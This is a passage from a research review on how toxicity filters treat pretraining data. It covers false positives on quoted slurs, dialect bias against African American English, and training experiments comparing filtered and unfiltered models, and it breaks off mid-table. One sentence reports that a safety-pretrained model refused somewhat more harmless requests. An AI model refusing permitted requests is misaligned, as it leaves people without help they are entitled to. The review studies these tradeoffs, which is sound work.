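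The false positive rate still depended on the group under discussion. With its original instructions, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12 percent of the replies about Jewish people but only about 1 percent of those about women or migrants. An average over all quotations would hide this difference, so a test needs enough harmless examples for each group.

Quotation marks may help less than one would expect. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29 percent of the replies that contained them and 7 percent of those that didn't, though very few replies had them and the difference could be chance. Gligorić and colleagues suspect that writers put quotation marks around especially severe language to distance themselves from it. If so, restoring quotation marks to a transcript would not be enough to prevent false positives.

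The speaker's attitude is probably a better clue. In a parallel test on false claims about Covid vaccines, the models made fewer mistakes when a reply rejected the claim bluntly, with words such as "fake" or "lies". Speakers often take longer to show disagreement, so a segment may end while a historian is still reading a racist letter aloud. The harmless chess comments also lacked such signals, because an attack on a chess piece doesn't call for condemnation.

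A more recent experiment suggests that classifiers can learn the distinction if they train on examples of it. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) generated written sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In 72 pairs, one sentence applied a slur to a woman and the other condemned the same slur. The best of five simple classifiers got both sentences right in 82 percent of the pairs. It flagged none of the 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the insults. A leading language model made no errors.

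The sentences came from templates, which makes them much easier to classify than real conversation. The labels are also wrong for pretraining data in at least one case. Yadav and Bhardwaj count a sentence meaning "She was called [slur]" as misogynistic use, but a witness describing harassment would say exactly that. The organizer similarly repeats the foreman's words without adding that they were wrong. A developer who used this definition would keep speakers who report an insult only if they also condemn it, so the definition of a mention has to include plain reports.

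## Testing for bias against dialects and informal speech

A filter can also flag harmless speech because of how someone talks, regardless of topic. Researchers have studied this mostly for African American English (AAE), and mostly with tweets. Only two of the studies in this section ran filters on transcripts of AAE conversations. People typed those transcripts, so the results don't reflect the extra errors that speech recognition software makes with Black speakers.

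### Bias in the labels

The best-known study, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), used two collections of tweets that paid online workers had labeled and other researchers were using to train classifiers. To find the tweets in African American English (AAE), Sap and colleagues used a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data on the places they were sent from.

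The researchers trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that workers had not labeled offensive, the first classifier labeled 46 percent of those in African American English (AAE) offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in mainstream English. The second classifier wrongly labeled 26 percent of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5 percent of mainstream ones.

The first collection came from searches for hate speech terms, so it is a poor sample of ordinary talk. On ordinary tweets, the first classifier gave tweets in AAE an average 39 percent chance of being offensive, compared with 19 percent for those in mainstream English. When Sap and colleagues grouped users by the race they had reported in a survey, the averages were 20 percent for Black users and 13.5 percent for white users. Perspective's toxicity scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with AAE in a random sample of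 tweets, though a large gap confined to a few tweets could still produce a correlation that small.

Part of the bias came from the workers. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether each tweet could offend anyone. These are the shares of AAE tweets that got a yes:

| What the workers knew | Said yes |
|---|---|
| Only the text | 42.5% |
| The tweet's likely dialect | 33.1% |
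| The author's likely race | 30.1% |

Some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, anyone labeling transcripts to test a filter should probably know the speaker's dialect, which they can usually identify by listening to the recording.

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found a similar gap in toxic-bert, a widely used classifier trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for 10,000 AAE tweets and 0.15 for 10,000 mainstream English ones, and the classifier flagged more of the AAE tweets at any threshold. But the median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must account for most of the gap. Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless and didn't control for swearing, so some of those high scores may have been correct.

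Ghimire and the later studies of tweets and web pages described below found AAE text with the same dialect program that Sap and colleagues used. The program identifies dialect by vocabulary, so if it mostly selects tweets full of slang, all of these studies will overstate classifiers' bias against AAE in general.

### The C4 word list

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, counted the AAE documents in versions of C4 with and without its word list, and their counts imply these losses:

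| | Before the word list | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Documents labeled AAE | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

The second row depends on the dialect program, which often mislabels web pages. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics or language technology checked a sample of the C4 documents it had labeled. They found AAE features in only about 30 percent of the texts that the program rated at least 80 percent likely to be AAE. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. Nearly 15 percent of the documents labeled AAE before filtering shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. So the 37 percent applies to a mixture of AAE, song lyrics and unrelated web text.

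A word list can't detect grammar, so all of that loss came from vocabulary, but it still changed the grammar a model would learn from. Before filtering, the AAE feature Deas and colleagues detected most often was a missing "is" or "are", as in "he running". It was far less common after filtering. Speakers who use that feature more, such as some Southern or working-class speakers, may therefore have lost more of their text than other AAE speakers.

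### Six tools on interviews, captions and tweets

The broadest test that includes speech comes from Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*. They used four sources:

- CORAAL, the Corpus of Regional African American Language, provided 142 human transcripts of interviews with Black Americans.
- Buckeye provided 39 human transcripts of interviews with white speakers from central Ohio.
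- YouTube provided automatic captions for 634 film reviews, each with one speaker. These are the only machine transcripts in the study.
- Twitter provided 250 AAE tweets and 250 mainstream ones.

Six tools scored every sentence. Three measure toxicity: Perspective, Detoxify and a version of Detoxify designed to reduce bias. VADER, TextBlob and Flair measure sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is.

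To measure AAE, Resende and colleagues typed up *Black Talk*, a dictionary by the linguist Geneva Smitherman with more than 1,800 entries, and counted the listed expressions in each sentence. They then used regression to estimate how the count was related to each tool's score, while holding constant the parts of speech and categories of words such as swearing. A positive number here means that sentences with more listed expressions got higher toxicity scores:

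| Tool | Interviews | YouTube captions | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Detoxify | 0.18 | Not significant | 0.18 |
| Detoxify, "unbiased" version | 0.21 | 0.13 | Not significant |

The size of these effects is hard to judge because the paper calls its method logistic regression, which normally predicts a yes-or-no outcome, not a score. The counts are scaled from 0, for a sentence with no listed expressions, to 1, for the sentence with the most. If the usual interpretation of logistic regression applies, a coefficient of 0.33 would raise a score of 0.10 to about 0.13 for a sentence with a count of 1. If the regression was linear, the same sentence would score 0.43.

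Resende and colleagues also compared sentences with similar meanings. For each tool, they paired sentences from the top 2.5 percent of scores with sentences from the bottom 2.5 percent. They kept the pairs that a language model rated as similar, provided that at least one sentence contained a listed expression:

| Sentence with the worse score | Interviews (243 pairs) | YouTube captions (568 pairs) |
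|---|---|---|
| Had more listed expressions | 77% | 48% |
| Had the same number | 11% | 15% |
| Had fewer | 12% | 37% |

Neither result is likely to be chance. On the face of it, the interview pairs are strong evidence that toxicity classifiers penalize spoken AAE.

### What the dictionary counted

That conclusion holds only if the dictionary count measures AAE, and the study's own totals suggest that on speech it doesn't. Dividing the number of listed expressions by the number of sentences gives these rates:

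| Source | Listed expressions per sentence |
|---|---|
| CORAAL, Black speakers | 0.96 |
| Buckeye, white speakers | 0.97 |
| YouTube, Black reviewers | 1.03 |
| YouTube, other reviewers | 1.03 |
| AAE tweets | 1.49 |
| Mainstream tweets | 1.04 |

White Ohioans used about one "AAE expression" per sentence, the same as the Black speakers in CORAAL, and more per interview (480 compared with 434). Black film reviewers used about 40 percent more of the listed expressions per video than other reviewers, but their reviews were also about 40 percent longer. The rate differed by group only in the tweets, which the dialect program had chosen partly for their vocabulary.

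The most likely explanation is that many dictionary entries are ordinary words with a special meaning in AAE. "Bad" can mean excellent, for example, but a program that matches words would also count it in "a bad cold". The interview coefficients therefore show that some fairly common words raise toxicity scores no matter who says them, but not that AAE raises them.

The regression also included the speakers' group, which made no significant difference in the interviews. With nearly 84,000 sentences, a large gap between Black and white speakers would probably have shown up. But the regression held swearing and listed expressions constant, so it would have missed any penalty AAE speakers receive for using those words. The paper doesn't compare how often each tool flags harmless sentences in CORAAL and in Buckeye, which would have been simpler and more useful.

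The matched pairs also pool results from all six tools, even though a sentence about a funeral can have very negative sentiment without being toxic. Flair, a sentiment tool, had by far the largest coefficient on the interviews, at 0.94 in the direction of negative sentiment. If most of the 243 pairs came from the sentiment tools, the 77 percent has little to do with toxicity. The pairs also don't compare Black speakers with white ones, since both speakers in a pair could be Ohioans. And nobody matched the sentences for length, although longer sentences can contain more listed expressions and more offensive words.

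Resende and colleagues repeated their analysis without the sentences that contained any of 363 swear words, and the results did not change significantly. Swearing alone therefore doesn't explain them, but this check doesn't rule out an effect of ordinary words.

The differences were small on the YouTube captions, which are the closest to what a pretraining filter would receive. Detoxify's was negligible, and Resende and colleagues suggest that a threshold as high as 0.55 might avoid most of the problem. The Common Pile used a threshold of 0.1 on its transcripts. Its classifiers were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but small differences in scores are most likely to matter at a low threshold.

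### Sixteen filters on web text and conversation

Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters that developers had used or considered for pretraining data. Only one detects toxicity. Another detects English, and the other 14 measure quality, for example by how closely a text resembles Wikipedia. The toxicity filter's results are especially relevant here because it comes from *Dolma*, as did the Common Pile's toxicity filter.

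The first experiment compared AAE and mainstream web pages. Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the toxicity filter, gave the AAE pages worse average scores. But the dialect program had selected the pages with an 80 percent cutoff, and most of the C4 texts it selected with the same cutoff turned out not to contain AAE. The AAE pages were also about a third shorter. The filters may have been reacting to song lyrics and short, messy pages as much as to dialect.

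In the second experiment, Deas and colleagues ran the filters on three kinds of AAE: 11,787 passages of CORAAL dialogue, 10,000 hip-hop lyrics and 50,000 tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the dialogue than the lyrics or tweets. Deas and colleagues expected this, because everyday speech has few of the distinctive words found in lyrics and on social media. When they give this count, they don't say whether the toxicity filter is among the 11, but at least ten must be language or quality filters.

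This suggests that results from tweets exaggerate the problem for transcripts. However, the experiment included no conversational speech from white speakers. A filter could remove less of CORAAL than of rap lyrics and still remove far more of CORAAL than of Buckeye. Deas and colleagues also compared only average scores, and two sources with the same average can lose very different amounts of text to a filter.

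Resende and colleagues studied conversations from both groups but measured dialect with a faulty count. Deas and colleagues tested a real pretraining filter, but only on conversations from one group. Somebody could run *Dolma*'s filter on CORAAL and Buckeye in an afternoon. If people then labeled a sample of the flagged sentences, the results would be more informative than either study's interview findings.

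### Separating dialect, register and swearing

AAE tweets differ from mainstream web pages in more than dialect. They are also informal, and they may contain more swearing. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate swearing from grammar. They trained new classifiers on the two tweet collections from the Sap study, then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder ones:

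| Label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (first classifier) | 96% | 64% |
| Abusive (second classifier) | 68% | 51% |
| Hate speech (second classifier) | 28% | 5% |

Grammar seemed to matter much less. The first classifier labeled 28 percent of all AAE tweets offensive, and between 25 and 29 percent of those with features such as "he be", "ain't" or a double negative. But the experiment compared AAE tweets only with other AAE tweets, not with mainstream versions of the same sentences, so it can't show that grammar has no effect. The list of grammatical features also included phrases that contained swear words, as well as "wanna" and "gonna", which most Americans say.

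The reworded tweets still got the offensive label more than twice as often as AAE tweets in general. Some may have been hostile in other ways, and the rewording was imperfect. Harris and colleagues checked 50 tweets and found that 78 percent had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning.

In some sentences, swearing and dialect can't be separated. In AAE, "his ass" can mean "him". Sap and colleagues found that Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95 and "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06. Harris and colleagues replaced "ass" with "butt", which is milder but keeps the same construction. A better test would replace the whole phrase with "him" and measure the effect of swearing and dialect together.

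Reclaimed slurs pose a similar problem. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review results from HateCheck, a set of written test sentences for hate speech classifiers. Four classifiers correctly passed only about 18 to 40 percent of the sentences with harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but nearly all of those with harmless profanity. The classifiers were designed to detect hate rather than rudeness, which may be why ordinary swearing caused so little trouble. A developer using a hate filter should therefore worry more about reclaimed slurs than about ordinary swearing, while one using a general toxicity filter should worry about both.

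Tweets and transcripts also differ in spelling. In an example from Resende and colleagues, Detoxify scored "I can't forget you" at 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.76. A speech recognizer would normally print the standard spelling for both, so transcription removes one reason for a high score.

To find out why a filter flags more of one group's speech, a developer needs comparisons that change one thing at a time:

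| What to test | What to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | AAE sentences and versions with mainstream grammar | Meaning, swearing, setting |
| Register | The same people chatting and giving a talk | Speaker, topic, swearing |
| Swearing | Segments with and without the swear word | Everything else |

Suppose a developer has three sets of harmless segments, with these invented numbers:

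| Recordings | Segments with swearing | Flagged when swearing | Flagged otherwise | Flagged overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures, mainstream English | 1% | 20% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Conversations, mainstream English | 10% | 20% | 1% | 2.9% |
| Conversations, AAE | 10% | 20% | 2% | 3.8% |

The filter flags the AAE conversations about three times as often as the lectures, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. Most of that gap, 1.7 points, comes from people swearing more in conversation than in lectures. The other 0.9 points come from dialect, because the filter flags 2 percent of the AAE segments without swearing and 1 percent of the mainstream ones. Training the filter on friendly swearing would reduce the gap due to swearing but do little about the gap due to dialect, which calls for training on harmless examples of AAE.

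Rewritten sentences can sound unnatural, so the developer should also compare real conversations of the same kind, such as the interviews in CORAAL and Buckeye. This will show how much harmless speech the filter removes from each group, though it won't isolate the cause of a gap. Ideally the developer would transcribe the audio from both collections with the recognizer used for the corpus, then score those transcripts and the human ones to see how much of the gap comes from recognition errors.

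A developer testing for this bias would need about 2,300 harmless segments from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between false positive rates of 1 and 2 percent. That assumes the segments are independent, but segments from the same person tend to resemble each other, so sampling more speakers will help more than taking extra segments from the same ones.

### Other varieties of English and other languages

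There is little evidence on other varieties of English, and most of it comes from artificially generated text. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) used software to convert written statements from ToxiGen into ten varieties, including Indian, Nigerian, Irish and Appalachian English. They then had three small language models rate how toxic each version was.

All three models agreed with the human ratings most often on standard English. For two of them, accuracy was 61 and 64 percent on standard English and 0.4 to 5.2 percentage points lower on the other varieties. Accuracy doesn't distinguish false positives from missed toxicity, so it can't show whether the models flagged too much or too little. These models are also far weaker than current ones.

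Faisal and colleagues included one set of machine transcripts. A speaker from Dhaka restated the test sentences in casual Bengali, and Google's speech recognizer transcribed the recordings. One model's accuracy fell from 61 percent on standard written Bengali to 55 percent on the transcripts, another's fell by less than a percentage point, and the third was more accurate on the transcripts. The test used only one speaker and can't separate recognition errors from the effects of dialect, so it is very weak evidence about Bengali speakers in general.

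For other languages, the most useful recent evidence comes from written test sentences. Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. They measured how often each system flagged harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, and how often it missed hateful sentences without slurs or explicit insults. These are some of the results for a word list and a toxicity classifier:

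| Language | Word list: harmless flagged | Word list: hate missed | Classifier: harmless flagged | Classifier: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 61% | 52% | 42% |
| Mandarin | 42% | 54% | 62% | 19% |
| French | 21% | 74% | 42% | 54% |
| Arabic | 4% | 100% | 44% | 52% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% | 100% | 58% | 19% |

The harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, so these rates are far higher than a filter would have on ordinary speech. The word list's results for Arabic and Hindi are still a useful warning. Judged only by false positives, the list would seem to treat Hindi speakers perfectly, but it detected nothing because the sentences were in Latin letters and the list was in Hindi script. Transcripts could have the same problem if a speech recognizer writes a language in a different script from the one the filter's word list uses.

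Comparing many languages also produces gaps by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter had a true error rate of 10 percent in each of ten languages, and was tested on 100 sentences per language, the best and worst results would differ by about 9 percentage points on average. A developer with a small test set could easily spend months fixing a filter for a language whose high error rate was due to chance.

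No study seems to have tested how toxicity filters treat people speaking English as a second language. The nearest evidence comes from detectors of AI-written text. According to *Style as a Confound* (2026), these detectors often wrongly flag more writing by non-native speakers than by native speakers, but most studies compare different groups of writers, who may also differ in topic and style. The same problem would affect a comparison of native and second-language speakers on podcasts. Recording both groups answering the same questions would be better, because a difference in flag rates couldn't then come from their choice of topic.

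## What a model loses when flagged text is removed

Researchers measure what a model loses to toxicity filtering by training the same kind of model on filtered and unfiltered versions of a corpus and comparing the results. Few teams have published such experiments, and their models have at most 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), which is tiny by 2026 standards. Nearly all of the training text was written, mostly web pages, and nobody tested machine transcripts separately. The results show what filtering can do to a model, but the effects may be larger or smaller for speech.

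### Less toxic writing, at a price

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4. They tried removing every document that Perspective scored above very low thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Only 0.6 percent of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, partly because a word list had already removed the crudest pages, but filtering at 0.05 removed 78 percent of the documents.

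The researchers then gave each model the openings of texts from the web and had it write 25 continuations of each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The last column gives results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a story passage.

| Training filter | Documents kept | Toxic continuation, harmless opening | Toxic continuation, toxic opening | LAMBADA accuracy |
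|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 34.9% |

The mildest filter was a decent tradeoff, reducing toxicity after harmless prompts by about a third and the LAMBADA score by less than two points. Tightening the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced toxicity after harmless prompts by only three more points and lowered the LAMBADA score by nine. The model trained with the strictest filter scored lower on LAMBADA than an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters, which scored 41.9 percent.

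Filtering the model's output worked better than any of the training filters. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model generate up to four versions of each continuation, and a separate classifier picked one with a low toxicity score. This cut the two toxicity figures to 5 and 31 percent without removing any training text. But it takes extra computation every time the model generates text, and a developer who releases the model for others to run can't enforce it.

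The strictest filter also raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by 7 percent on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34 percent on those most likely to be. Before filtering, loss was almost identical on Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more for actresses. Loss also rose more for text about Asian, African and Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for AAE tweets than for mainstream ones. Welbl and colleagues plot these gaps but don't give the values. They identified the AAE tweets with the dialect program that seems to favor slang.

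Perspective was probably wrong about some of the remaining toxicity. When prompted with AAE tweets, the strictest model produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic for 22 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for mainstream tweets. Human raters found no such gap in a sample of 100 continuations per dialect.

### What happened to the word "gay"

In the same study, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1 percent of the unfiltered model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, compared with 30.2 percent for the model with the strictest training filter. These percentages cover only the continuations that scored above 0.5, not all of each model's output.

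Neither number is a share of everything the model wrote. The word appeared in 0.7 percent of all the unfiltered model's continuations, and Welbl and colleagues don't give the matching figure for the filtered model. The share among flagged continuations can rise simply because other kinds of flagged text disappear. Suppose each model writes 10,000 continuations, with these invented totals:

| Model | Flagged | Flagged and containing "gay" | Share |
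|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Filtered, if few flags remain | 54 | 16 | 30% |
| Filtered, if more flags remain | 120 | 36 | 30% |

In the second row, the model produces the same number of flagged mentions of "gay" as before, and in the third it produces more than twice as many. The published percentages fit both cases, so they don't show that filtering made the model write about gay people more often or with more hostility.

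The results show that a flag became a poor guide to whether output was toxic. One of the researchers read 50 random continuations and judged 32 percent harmless, 34 percent toxic and the rest unclear. In the wider human ratings, raters judged most of the highest-scoring continuations harmless once the team had applied its strongest measures. A description of an India pale ale scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons scored 0.95.

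As with lectures, precision falls when real toxicity is rare. A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower measured toxicity would increasingly remove beer reviews and harmless mentions of gay people.

### Recognizing toxicity and answering questions

A model trained on little toxic text may also be worse at identifying it. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some of them on versions of C4 or the Pile filtered with Perspective. Their version of C4 had not been filtered with the word list, so they could test the list separately. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

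To test recognition, they gave each model further training on labeled examples of toxic and harmless text, including ToxiGen and the dynamically generated hate datasets. The results for C4 are percentage changes from the unfiltered model:

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic writing | Recognizing toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
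| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Word list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | Not given |

The word list reduced toxic writing about as much as the 0.7 threshold did, but it removed half as much data again.

Almost all of the recognition lost at the strictest threshold was on the hardest examples. Given one toxic and one harmless entry from the last round of the dynamically generated hate data, the unfiltered model would score the toxic one higher 84 percent of the time, and the filtered model 76 percent. On ToxiGen, the filtered model lost less than one point. Developers who use language models to label training data for their filters might get worse labels from a heavily filtered model.

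Question answering evidently depends on which text a filter removes as well as how much. Longpre and colleagues warn that the filtered models may have done worse at it only because they had less text to learn from, but their own results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. A quality filter that removed 54 percent of C4 still improved question answering by 0.7 percent, and the inverse toxicity filter improved it while removing 8 percent.

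The toxicity filter may have removed some unusually useful text. Highly toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as the average document and had better quality scores than documents with low toxicity. In the Pile, books had both the most toxic content and some of the highest quality scores. But Longpre and colleagues trained each version of the model only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

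### Adding toxic text to make a model less toxic

Most people use models that developers have trained further after pretraining, partly to make them more polite. For these models, the toxicity left by pretraining may matter less than how easily later training can reduce it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding toxic text instead of removing it. They trained Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus enough text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, to make up 0 to 25 percent of the mixture. They trained two models on each mixture.

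Their proposed mechanism starts with how a model represents concepts. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| among all other concepts j

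Here each v is a concept's direction, with length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another concept.

Entanglement can cause side effects in activation steering, which shifts the model's internal numbers away from the toxicity direction as it generates text. Suppose the directions for toxicity and anger overlap by 0.8. Shifting those numbers one unit away from toxicity then also shifts them 0.8 units away from anger, which may make the model worse at describing an angry customer. If the overlap were 0.2, the shift away from anger would be a quarter as large.

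Li and colleagues propose that when a model rarely sees toxic text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of more common concepts, and that more toxic examples make the representation more distinct. They showed part of this in a toy model that had to store 12 patterns in 4 dimensions. As the rare patterns became more common in the training data, their representations overlapped less with those of other patterns.

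They trained a simple classifier on the signals from each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, rather than measuring entanglement in the model itself. On average, these classifiers recognized toxic text about one percentage point more accurately in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan data than in the clean one. A few heads improved much more, and steering uses only the best 30. This result fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't establish that reduced overlap is the reason.

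The best results came from about 10 percent 4chan data. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of openings, and the loss on ordinary web text. DPO trains a model further on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Later treatment | 4chan share | ToxiGen openings | Web openings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
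| Weak steering | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium steering | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

At any given strength, steering left the 4chan model less toxic than the clean one, but medium and strong steering also worsened its predictions more. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model, which had similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on the ToxiGen openings (8 versus 20) but no better on the web openings (14 versus 13).

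The DPO results are better evidence for the idea, because the losses were nearly equal and the 4chan model was clearly less toxic on both sets. Ordinary training on example answers gave the 4chan model only a slight advantage. It also seemed to resist attacks a little better under strong steering (38.5 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent), but with 200 attacks the difference could be due to chance.

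A model pretrained on 4chan is more toxic until someone detoxifies it, which is a drawback for a developer who releases the pretrained model. The experiment also lacks a control for conversational style. 4chan contains informal, argumentative conversation as well as abuse, and C4 has relatively little such conversation. Some of the benefit might have come from the slang and the arguing, in which case harmless forum posts or podcast transcripts would have helped too.

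### The case for filtering

The harm that Welbl and Longpre measured may be partly avoidable. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) replaced the text that each filter removed with clean text, so that every model trained on the same amount of text. They trained models with 160 million to about a billion parameters on a billion tokens of web text. One filter was a word list, and the other removed any text that Detoxify scored above 0.25.

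They also tested a method of their own, IF-Guide, which keeps the toxic text but trains the model not to imitate it:

1. For each token in the training data, the method estimates how much learning to predict it would make toxic continuations more likely, compared with harmless ones.
2. It selects the tokens with the largest effect and their immediate neighbors, up to 2 percent of the data.
3. During training, the model gets credit for predicting ordinary tokens and a penalty for predicting the selected ones.

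In symbols, the model minimizes

−(sum of log p over ordinary tokens) + λ × (sum of log p over selected tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token, and λ, the strength of the penalty, was 1. These are the results for Pythia-1B, one of the larger models. The toxicity columns show how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, first according to Detoxify and then according to a classifier trained on ToxiGen. Perplexity is another measure of prediction error, so lower is better.

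| Method | Toxic (Detoxify) | Toxic (ToxiGen classifier) | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 56% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Word list | 45% | 46% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Detoxify filter | 36% | 41% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 43% | 41% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| IF-Guide | 7% | 23% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

The Detoxify filter reduced toxicity substantially with almost no measured harm to the model. Its advantage was smaller when a different classifier measured toxicity, so part of the improvement was specific to Detoxify. IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more but made the model noticeably worse at prediction. When IF-Guide was applied to models that had already finished pretraining, toxicity still fell sharply and fluency barely declined.

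The small performance loss from Detoxify filtering is weak evidence about false positives, because Coalson and colleagues measured perplexity and LAMBADA accuracy only on texts that Detoxify scored below 0.25. If Detoxify wrongly flags a sermon, the sermon is missing from both the training data and the test. The model could have become much worse at predicting sermons without any change in these scores.

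Other evidence for filtering comes from studies that combined it with other measures. *Safety Pretraining* trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and reduced the share of successful attempts to draw harmful answers from it, from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. Scores on standard benchmarks held up, though the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. But the project also rewrote harmful pages as educational text, added dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and tagged unsafe passages, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to deletion. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that measures of this kind work better when they start at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

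Filtering has worked best for removing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models that lacked dangerous biological knowledge after filtering and stayed largely ignorant of it when others tampered with them. Filtering for toxicity has not had the same lasting effect. *Deep Ignorance* suggests, speculatively, that this is because toxicity is a tendency rather than a body of knowledge. A model needs very few facts to insult someone, whereas it needs technical knowledge to help with a weapon.

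In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, filtering became more effective as the models grew, so the toxicity results from small models may not hold for large ones. Later training could still shape how the filtered models behaved on medical topics. This is some evidence against the idea that a model must read a lot of bad material before it can learn to handle it, but nobody has shown the same for toxicity.

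Developers still filter pretraining data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other "not safe for work" content from the pretraining data, then training a second model for safety and combining its behavior with that of a more capable model. The report gives no threshold or error rate for the filtering.

### Why none of this isolates false positives

All the filters in these experiments removed harmless text along with toxic text. When a filtered model got worse, the cause could have been the loss of either or, unless the team replaced what it removed, the smaller corpus.

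Much of the removed text was probably harmless. Welbl's strictest filter removed 78 percent of C4, and at least 77 of those 78 percentage points came from documents that Perspective rated more likely harmless than toxic. Losing harmless text may therefore have caused much of the damage, but we can't tell from the experiment how much.

Ordinary filters also flag a mixture of text worth removing and text worth keeping. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters, including the C4 word list and a *Dolma* classifier, on web sentences and had two linguistics students judge 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. The *Dolma* classifier flagged a sentence describing how to examine a wart.

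Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so that percentage doesn't estimate the filters' usual precision. They also asked the students whether to remove each sentence, not whether it was toxic, and the students often disagreed with each other. The team trained no model, so the audit doesn't show whether losing the wart sentence matters.

### An experiment that would

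To isolate the cost of false positives, a developer would have to separate the flagged text into toxic and harmless parts before training. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a filter flags 640 of 10,000 transcript segments, of which 150 are toxic and 490 are harmless. The developer could build four corpora:

| Corpus | 150 toxic segments | 490 harmless segments | Replacement segments |
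|---|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | Kept | Kept | 0 |
| Only toxic removed | Removed | Kept | 150 |
| Only harmless removed | Kept | Removed | 490 |
| Both removed | Removed | Removed | 640 |

The replacements would be unflagged transcripts chosen at random, with the same total length as the segments they replace. All four corpora would then be equally long, so differences between the models couldn't come from the amount of text. The last corpus is what an ordinary filter produces, and the second is what a filter with no false positives would produce.

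The main test would be how well each model predicts new harmless speech that the filter also flags. With invented losses, the comparison might look like this:

| Corpus | Loss on harmless flagged speech |
|---|---|
| Everything kept | 2.80 |
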